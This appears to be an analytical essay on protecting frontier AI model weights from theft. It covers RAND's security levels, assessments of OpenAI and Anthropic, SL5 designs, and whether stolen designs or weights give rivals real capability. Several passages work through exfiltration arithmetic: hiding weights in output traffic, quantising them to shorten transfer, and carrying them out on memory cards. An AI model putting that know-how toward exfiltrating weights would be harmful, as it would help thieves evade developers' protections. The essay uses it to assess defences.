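A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model itself, not just the imitation that distillation produces. Most public discussion of how hard weights are to steal uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND.

### The RAND scale

RAND's team sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. It also listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI, access to isolated data or networks, physical entry, supply chains, and human intelligence operations. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these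 methods somewhere.

Each of the five Security Levels is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
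| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should withstand. The study lists minimum measures for each level. At SL3, for example, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.

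The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If the chance of getting through any one layer is q, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through k layers is

qᵏ

If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each layer of defence, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is 9 per cent for two layers, 0.8 per cent for four and less than 0.01 per cent for eight. But real layers are seldom fully independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one corrupt administrator can switch them all off, the attacker's chance never falls below 5 per cent, however many layers the developer adds. RAND warns of a similar problem with stray copies of the weights: a thief who finds a less secure copy can ignore the defences around the main one.

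### What the experts could judge

RAND interviewed 31 or 32 experts for the study (the methods chapter says 32, the conclusion 31), including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It asked them to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack method in a single operation. RAND showed them the provisional scores, invited objections and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average.

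For these scores, the experts assumed an attack on an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus any specific defence that the method is meant to overcome. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a state would probably steal the weights, and multiplying scores together would not give the chance of a complete theft.

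The scores are more useful for deciding which defences belong at which level. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so only developers worried about states need to defend against them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about what states can do, particularly with side channels and large stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and SL4 and SL5 depend on those questions.

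Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to ask such experts instead of counting the few known thefts, but it also means that outsiders cannot check their answers. The scores describe 2024, before AI models could build complete cyber attacks, so they probably understate what a less skilled attacker can do today.

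### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied both developers' security. She told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

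The difference between "at" and "just below" is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the scale. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed about whether the SL3 list should be slightly stricter or slightly looser. The claim that both companies are well short of SL4 is more important, and neither disputed it in its published replies. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation with government.

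Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine previously unknown software flaws into new attacks. It protects its weights to its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied to a released model in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, says that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not those insiders and states.

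ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse but do not match exactly. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered employees in general, and state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". RAND's SL3 includes insiders and does not exclude sophisticated ones. This difference may be one reason an assessor would rate Anthropic slightly below SL3, even if ASL-3 worked as intended.

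The risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and restrictions on which programs can run. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. This is reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell which controls are reliable.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. As it blocks fraudulent accounts and makes distillation less rewarding, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. It is also spreading its models over more data centres, whose owners differ in how well they protect them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers it rents. Anthropic's deputy security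 chief, Jason Clinton, responded with a note that the post's author was unsure how to interpret.

The forum post's principle seems right as long as the host can read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights. The TEE.fail attack has since shown that someone with physical access can defeat current versions.

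Developers are also recruiting people who know how foreign intelligence services work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. RAND's requirements for SL4 include this kind of experience.

### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time, partly because nobody had yet developed some of the equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out what developers would have to start building now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years to work, and the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Its acknowledged contributors include Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey.

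The design starts with a network that has no outside connection. The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, each in a single building, which hold the weights and the computers that train or run the model. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The secure rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding blocks the electromagnetic emissions that a side-channel attack would use. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

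Some protection against states depends on chips that developers cannot yet buy. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, to protect model weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chips take years to design, so a developer has to persuade its suppliers to add the protection long before it needs the chips.

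RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more modest, purpose-built SL5 facility that only runs finished models. One of its main components is the data diode, a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction, typically because one end has a light source and the other only a detector. If a diode carries questions into the facility, the weights cannot leave through it. But the model's answers still have to get out, so a diode alone is not enough to protect the weights.

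RAND says that developers could build such a facility today with proven technology. Its software would be fixed and its connections limited, so this is less of a reversal of RAND's 2024 verdict than it sounds. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and trial projects, which leaves out most of what AI companies do.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could ease this conflict by letting researchers submit experiments and receive the results without being able to read the weights.

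### What it would cost in research speed

Researchers typically revise and rerun code on a model, often many times a day. In a weight enclave, they would have to get each version tested and signed first. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this disruption by allowing quick, unreviewed experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network. They offer no similar solution for training one model across several sites, which their limits on outgoing data might make infeasible. They suggest that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives, but they call this speculative.

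There appears to be no published estimate of how much security measures slow development in total. If the slowdown were 20 per cent, a developer would after a year be about 2.4 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If it led its rival by nine months and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the measures would on average preserve more of the lead than they lost only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 27 percentage points (2.4 / 9 ≈ 0.27).

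That threshold is probably too low, because a thief who takes only the weights still lacks the methods for building the next model, so a theft would erase only part of the lead. But the calculation covers only the commercial or strategic race. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into power stations, the harm would not depend on who was ahead.

### Limiting outgoing data

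The cap on outgoing data is the one SL5 measure whose effect anyone can estimate with simple arithmetic. A file of S bytes takes

t = 8S / B

seconds to send over a link that carries B bits a second. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1.05 terabytes, so at 1 gigabit and at 10 megabits a second the times are

8 × 1.05 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 hours

8 × 1.05 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 840,000 seconds ≈ 9.7 days

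The model's ordinary answers have to fit under the same cap. A token of text takes about four bytes, so 1,000 researchers each reading ten tokens a second need only 0.32 megabits a second in total. At that rate, sending out the weights would take about 304 days. If a popular public service sends out a trillion tokens a day, that is 4 terabytes, nearly four times the size of the weights. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would have them all in 26 days.

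This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues say that output limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They mainly consider a company that uses its best model for its own AI research, where this condition is easier to meet. Even there, it could fail if thousands of AI agents produced far more text than people could read.

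A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Quantising them from eight bits to four halves the file with little loss of quality, which cuts the transfer time from 9.7 days to 4.9. Two bits would cut it to 2.4 days but damage the model more. A developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that a rival would still want. The developer can also compress its own traffic, perhaps to a third of its size for ordinary text, which recovers much of the capacity lost to a lower cap.

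A cap also does little against distillation, because a useful set of answers is much smaller than the weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 32-billion-weight student on about 800,000 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, these would take up 16 gigabytes and pass through a 10-megabit-per-second link in 3.6 hours. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to protect outputs as well as weights.

Slowing a thief down also doesn't help much if nobody notices the theft. RAND points out that the most advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years, so even 304 days may not be long enough on its own. But if a developer replaces its model every few months, a thief that slow would end up with fragments of several old models.

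Physical theft bypasses the cap. A memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold 1.05 terabytes, and someone who carries a full one out in ten minutes moves data at 14 gigabits a second. Searches, bans on personal devices and the rule that nobody works alone are the main defences against this. The SL5 design also creates a new target for theft, because transfers too large for the cap have to move between enclaves on physical drives. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless as long as the key is kept elsewhere.

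Encryption may become less dependable. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema notes that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Weights captured this way would probably be out of date by the time anyone could read them. Thiergart and colleagues were already unsure whether encryption could protect long-distance links against the most capable states.

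### Methods that leave in an employee's memory

A description of a new training method might fit on one page, or 3,000 bytes, which is 350 million times smaller than the model in the example above. It would pass through the 10-megabit link in about two thousandths of a second. An employee could also memorise the main ideas and explain them to someone in Beijing, leaving almost no evidence. Linwei Ding, by contrast, copied files from Google, which left evidence that prosecutors could show a jury.

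Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to this kind of know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They identified 44 ways of obtaining it and defined five insight security levels, which a developer would apply in addition to protecting its weights. A developer could reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

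The lower insight levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The central measure from level 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people understand the whole. Level 3 adds formal rules on which information is sensitive and a programme to detect disloyal staff. At levels 4 and 5, a developer would need isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

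These restrictions would probably hurt research more than anything a developer does to protect weights, because containing an idea requires limiting what researchers tell each other, while securing a file does not. Many improvements come from someone hearing about another team's problem. Researchers who dislike the rules can also leave, quite possibly for a competitor with looser ones, and take what they know with them.

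The benefit could still be large. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a rival that learned a year's worth of methods and could use them would need only about a third as much computing power to train a comparable model.

### Whether to aim for state-proof security

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Past breaches of American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme strongly support this view, since all of them had invested heavily in security. An attacker needs only one way in, so a developer has to protect its staff, suppliers, buildings and software all the time. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" thwart most such operations.

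The opposing view is that a developer's security doesn't have to be perfect. Even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful of operations. If stealing a model requires that level of priority, the state has to give up another target and risk exposing undisclosed software flaws it has spent years collecting. A rival has cheaper options, including distillation and open-weight models. A stolen model also soon becomes outdated, and the thief needs enough chips to run it.

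High costs may not deter the attackers who matter most. If a model cost $2 billion to train and a state had an even chance of stealing it, an operation costing nearly $1 billion could be worthwhile. RAND points out that the true cost could be far lower, because a state can reuse tools and people it already has.

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. If it mainly gives its owner a commercial lead, a delay of several months is very useful, and so is a defence that stops most states but not all. But a single theft of a model that could help design biological weapons could be disastrous, so making thefts rarer is much less reassuring. A developer that cannot protect such a model might do better not to train it, or to train it only inside a facility that the government helps to defend.

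Rosen thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND also consulted for its 2024 study, thinks the government should require them to do more. Both proposals make sense for SL4 and SL5, since a private company can't vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency, and few companies will accept slower research if their competitors don't have to.

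A more optimistic minority of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are close to adequate protection. Even the optimists would want both companies to finish SL3, and those who favour raising the attacker's costs would want most of SL4 as well, so the dispute hardly affects what the companies should do next, but it does affect whether they should start paying now for SL5 buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prepare these early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. A company that orders them only once it has a model too dangerous to lose would have to protect that model for years with its existing security.

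## Whether possession of a design gives a rival the capability

It makes sense to spend heavily on keeping something from a rival only if the rival could use it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that stolen designs for advanced weapons help a thief much less than most people assume. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a latecomer can catch up quickly and cheaply by skipping the innovator's research costs and dead ends. They accept that this worked around 1900, but argue that it no longer works for the most advanced weapons, even for a state that spies on a huge scale.

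### The argument from complexity

The argument starts from the claim that weapons have become far more complex. By the Gillis' figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component can interfere with others, for example through heat or stray electrical signals. A machine with n components has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that might clash. Going from 500 components to 300,000 multiplies the components by 600 and the pairs by about 360,000. Most pairs never affect each other, so this exaggerates the difficulty. The counts are also doubtful. Tupolev's team measured about 105,000 parts in a B-29 in 1945, which suggests that the Gillis' sources counted different things in different decades.

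The growth in software is harder to dispute. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects.

The more complex a design is, the more industry an imitator needs before a stolen copy is useful. The Gillis use the term "absorptive capacity" for the laboratories, factories, test sites and skilled staff that turn foreign information into a working product. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year, but military production has since become too specialised for such a switch. John Walker's spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine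 propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union then illegally bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, so a rival can sometimes acquire the missing industry as well.

The last premise concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organisations have but nobody has written down. Engineers on a new aircraft make many choices by judgement and trial and error, and the drawings show what they chose but often not why. The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 1990s and 2000s, it had few records of how to make it, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Producing it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

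A single defector could not supply all the missing knowledge either, because each engineer knows only a fraction of what the team knows. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. The Gillis also cite the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge can hardly be stolen if it cannot be written down.

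The premises support the Gillis' conclusion that theft saves an imitator little time or money, because the imitator still has to build most of the innovator's industry and repeat much of its trial and error. The Gillis do not claim that China or anyone else must fail.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

The Gillis test this on two cases chosen to favor the opposing view. Germany copied a British battleship before the First World War despite many disadvantages as an imitator, while China struggled to match an American fighter even though it had enormous advantages.

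HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in 1906. It had steam turbines, a main armament of only big guns, and the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building its own. Its navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but its shipyards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the building programme, obstructed German research on turbines because he feared that costlier ships would lose him political support.

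Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. Its steelmaker Krupp supplied 6-inch armour about as effective as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by the Gillis' figures, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones. The case is meant to show that a good general industry was once enough to catch up.

The F-22, a stealth fighter that can fly faster than sound without afterburners, entered American service in 2005. China had the wreckage of an F-117 stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in 1999. According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China also recruited Western engineers, assembled Russian fighters under licence, and spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015.

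China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, roughly two decades after work began, which is about as long as the F-22 took. The Gillis judged the J-20 inferior, because features on its sides and rear made it easier to detect and its small forward wings enlarged its radar echo from the front. Its intended engine was not ready, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015. China had trouble with older designs too. At one point the engines in its version of the Russian Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

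Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The Gillis cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and call the saving 14 to 20 per cent, but those figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. Stolen designs should mainly cut development costs, which the price of an aircraft may not reflect. The Gillis also note that the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it. Presumably much of that would have gone on new tooling and replacements for obsolete electronics, which have little to do with forgotten know-how.

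### What the critics objected to

Gady interviewed Andrea and Mauro Gilli for The Diplomat. Andrea Gilli said that engineers and defence managers largely agreed with the article and that most of the resistance came from political scientists, who usually objected that a state with enough will succeeds. Mauro Gilli replied that China had been working on this kind of engine since the 1980s and had not lacked will or money.

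Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation and later a Pentagon official, was among those whose work the article criticised. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in letters to the same journal, published with the Gillis' reply as *Correspondence* (2019). In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, how fast a force adopts a new technology depends on what it can afford and how far it can reorganise itself to use the technology at scale. He and the Gillis agree that having a design is not enough, but he expects a rival to have more trouble using a weapon than making it.

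In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, another scholar of military technology, questions the choice of cases. He argues that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided munitions a better modern counterpart to the Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those more effectively than stealth.

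The battleship and the fighter differ in kind as well as period, so comparing them cannot show whether imitation has become harder over time or was always harder for some weapons than for others. Evidence from simple weapons suggests that it was always harder for some. The Soviet Union took two to four years to field its copy of the Sidewinder missile, and the United States took under three and a half to put its copy of the Shahed drone into combat, although the Gillis say weapons had become vastly more complex in between. But American industry was far ahead of Iran's, so the drone was an easy test. The Gillis also count Stalin's Soviet Union among the states that imitated easily, which is hard to reconcile with the 900 factories and institutes that worked on the Tu-4.

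Farley also argued that China was still ahead of everyone except the United States. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little for a machine that must avoid detection. A couple of badly tightened fasteners can make a stealth aircraft detectable. They also stressed how slowly stealth had spread, although a Soviet physicist had published the theory in 1962. This slow spread is strong evidence that knowing a principle does not confer the ability to apply it. It is less convincing as evidence that second place is worth little, since an aircraft that the best American radars can detect may still evade those of China's neighbours.

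### Fighters and drones since 2019

China's later progress has weakened the Gillis' best evidence, the J-20's engine. By the early 2020s new J-20s were flying with Chinese engines, and outside estimates now suggest that China has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying. According to US officials, Pakistan used a Chinese-made J-10, a less advanced fighter than the J-20, to shoot down at least two Indian aircraft with missiles in May 2025. This fits Farley's view that China has done particularly well with guided weapons.

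None of this shows how stealthy the J-20 is or how good its software is. Gilli and Gilli warned in 2018 that outsiders can learn almost nothing about either from an aircraft's shape. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), a sceptical opinion piece in Asia Times, puts China's planned H-20 stealth bomber 27 years behind the American B-2.

It is also unclear how much theft contributed. If China succeeded mainly by spending three decades building an aircraft industry, the Gillis were right about how a country gains the capability and perhaps too pessimistic about how quickly. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) says that China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology and combining it with its own research has produced good results in some major areas, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the limits.

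China has invested in countermeasures to stealth, such as low-frequency radar. Its wavelength of about two metres is comparable to the size of a fighter's tail fins, so shaping the aircraft hides it less well. But longer waves make a broader beam. With an aerial ten metres wide, the beam spreads by about 2 / 10 = 0.2 radians, so it is 40 km across at a distance of 200 km. Signal processing can narrow the target's position, but guiding a missile to it is much harder. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes these sensors as unproven or limited by poor accuracy, clutter and vulnerability to electronic warfare.

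Cheap drones are a harder case for the Gillis' theory. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were harder to build than people thought. Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of uncrewed systems a year. This does not necessarily refute the theory, which covers state-of-the-art weapons, but the theory matters less if rivals can do a lot of damage with imperfect copies of simple weapons.

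### A lithography machine in Shenzhen

The best recent test of the tacit knowledge premise comes from chipmaking. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially. They cost around $250 million each, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. The report relies largely on two unnamed people familiar with the project, and the Chinese government did not comment.

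A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest detail it can print in one exposure is about

d = k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good factories. The best machines that use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, it gives 12. Factories can print finer circuits with DUV by exposing the wafer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

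EUV light is hard to make and even harder to steer. The machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma at some 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits the light. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the machine uses mirrors, but even very good ones reflect only about 70 per cent of it. After ten mirrors, 2.8 per cent (0.7¹⁰) is left. If each mirror reflected 60 per cent, only 0.6 per cent would be left, so a modest drop in reflectivity would remove nearly four-fifths of the useful light. ASML buys its optics from the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make.

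The Chinese team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. Some worked under false names. China had begun recruiting semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk. The filming looks like an attempt to record knowledge that engineers don't normally write down.

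By early 2025, China's prototype was producing EUV light. It was many times larger than ASML's machine, after attempts to match that machine's size had failed. It had not made a working chip, and its optics were the main weakness. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* still described the EUV machine as years from production.

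The veterans' importance supports the Gillis' claim that parts and drawings are not enough. But their recruitment also shows how a state can acquire the missing knowledge, since a group hired from the same company can bring much more of it than a single engineer. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. If China needs five to get to a first working chip, imitation will have saved it a great deal of time, even though that is a lower standard than a commercial chip. Continued failure with the mirrors would support the Gillis' claim, because China hired people from ASML but apparently could not obtain Zeiss's skills in the same way.

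### How far the argument reaches AI

Gilli and Gilli expected imitation to become even harder as weapons became more autonomous, because forces would have to learn by trial and error how to fit AI into them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives some support to this view. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier, from technical problems to oversight. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". Sensors and computers add weight, and the best object detectors that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. To get the full benefit of autonomous drones, the military would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply, which could be slow, since Steckler notes that the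 Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test.

His figures from the American campaign in Iran show that a better model can add little when something else is the limit. An official told him or his sources that computer vision had raised the number of targets a day the military could process from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions evidently limited strikes more than the software did, although processing a target is not the same as approving a strike on it. A rival that stole the model but had a tenth of the aircraft would gain much less from it.

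However, these barriers also slow the model's owner. The US military has lawful access to some of the best models and still adopts them slowly. A thief's lack of data or doctrine protects the United States only where American forces have already solved that problem themselves. Russia has years of experience in drone warfare that most American units lack, and for some purposes it might put a stolen American model to use sooner than American forces would.

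The case against extending the Gillis' argument to AI is that stolen weights are a finished product rather than a design. Someone who steals the drawings of a fighter jet still has to build the aircraft, and tacit knowledge matters most at that stage. For a model, the equivalent of manufacturing is training, which the developer has already finished. The weights contain the results of the researchers' judgement and failed experiments, whether or not anyone wrote the reasons down. The copy works just as well if the thief doesn't know why a weight has a particular value, and the developer usually doesn't know either.

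Complexity is not a barrier to copying a model. A computer can check every bit of a copied file and repeat the transfer if one is wrong, so a model with a trillion weights is no harder to reproduce accurately than a small one. A stealth aircraft, by contrast, can lose its advantage because three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

The same is true of any software, including a fighter's flight-control code, which the Gillis consider among the hardest parts to develop. But that code suits one airframe with particular engines and sensors, so a copy would be of little use in a different aircraft. A drone's recognition model is somewhat similar because it is tuned to a certain camera and landscape. A large language model, however, takes in text or pictures from almost any source and runs on general-purpose chips. The thief needs engineers who can run it across many of those chips,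 but they can learn to do this with open-weight models.

The premise that a copier needs the maker's tacit knowledge to match the original's performance thus fails for weights, but it still holds for developing the next model. A thief also still needs absorptive capacity, though of a narrower kind. It doesn't need the industry that trained the model, but it does need computers to run it and, for most military uses, data, sensors, doctrine and trained people.

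A rival that steals a model still needs the means to use it, and how much this protects the owner depends on the task. A model that guides aircraft to targets needs an air force around it. One that finds flaws in software or sorts intercepted messages needs far less, because its inputs and outputs are already on computers. Steckler expects institutional inertia to slow even purely digital tools, but considers them simpler to build and scale than drones. An intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks would have the staff, data and procedures to start using such a model almost at once.

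## Hardware and model weights compared as sources of advantage

An intelligence agency that stole a large language model could use it quickly only if it had the chips to run it, which it would have to get separately. A smuggled chip is also of no use without a model. A captured radar, by contrast, works once someone has connected the power and learned the controls.

| | Captured sensor | Diverted AI chip | Stolen weight file |
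|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second copy | High: the rival needs materials, tools and skilled workers | The black-market price of another chip | Almost nothing |
| What the rival needs to use it | Operators, power and spare parts | Servers, software, electricity and a model | Chips and engineers, plus data and trained people for most military uses |
| Can the rival improve it? | A little, by replacing parts | Not the chip, but better models can run on it | Yes, by retraining it |
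| How fast it dates | Over years, unless the owner changes tactics | Over a few years, as newer chips appear | Within months, compared with models anyone can download |
| Does the owner notice? | Nearly always | Sometimes, at an audit or location check | Perhaps never |
| Can the owner cancel or sabotage it? | No, but it can replace any cryptographic keys | Not at present, though the maker can refuse support | Not after the theft, but it could plant a flaw beforehand |

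### What a stolen model costs to run

The size of the best closed models is secret, so any estimate has to use a model whose size is public. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. The rest belong to specialised parts that it uses for other tokens.

At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,050 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so eight of them hold 1,128 gigabytes and the model just fits. A thief could run it for a small team of analysts on a single server.

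Suppose instead that the thief wants 100,000 agents, meaning copies of the model that work through tasks on their own, each writing 50 tokens a second. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. The H200 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so the number of chips is

(2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 100,000 × 50) / (2 × 10¹⁵ × u) ≈ 245 / u

where u is the share of the chip's peak speed that the thief achieves. At 20 per cent utilisation this comes to roughly 1,200 chips, and at 5 per cent to roughly 5,000.

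Agents on long tasks would probably need more than that, because the calculation omits the key-value cache, the data a model stores about everything an agent has read and written so far. In DeepSeek's V3, whose design keeps this cache unusually small, it takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so an agent that has processed 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes. The chips have to read an agent's whole cache, as well as the weights, for each new token. At 50 tokens a second, they have 20 milliseconds per token, in which an H200 can read 96 gigabytes. If 64 chips share one copy of the weights, each chip uses about 16 of those gigabytes for weights and can serve 11 agents with the rest. The thief then needs about 9,000 chips. Newer designs that read only part of the cache would reduce that number.

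The estimate also leaves out networking, spare machines, staff, and the documents and code that agents read, which can contain far more tokens than the agents write. A closed model with twice as many active weights would need about twice as much computation.

A state can afford this. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts about 80,000 chips in the largest known smuggling case. The servers containing them were worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 per chip. At that price, 9,000 chips cost $280 million, though smugglers charge up to twice as much.

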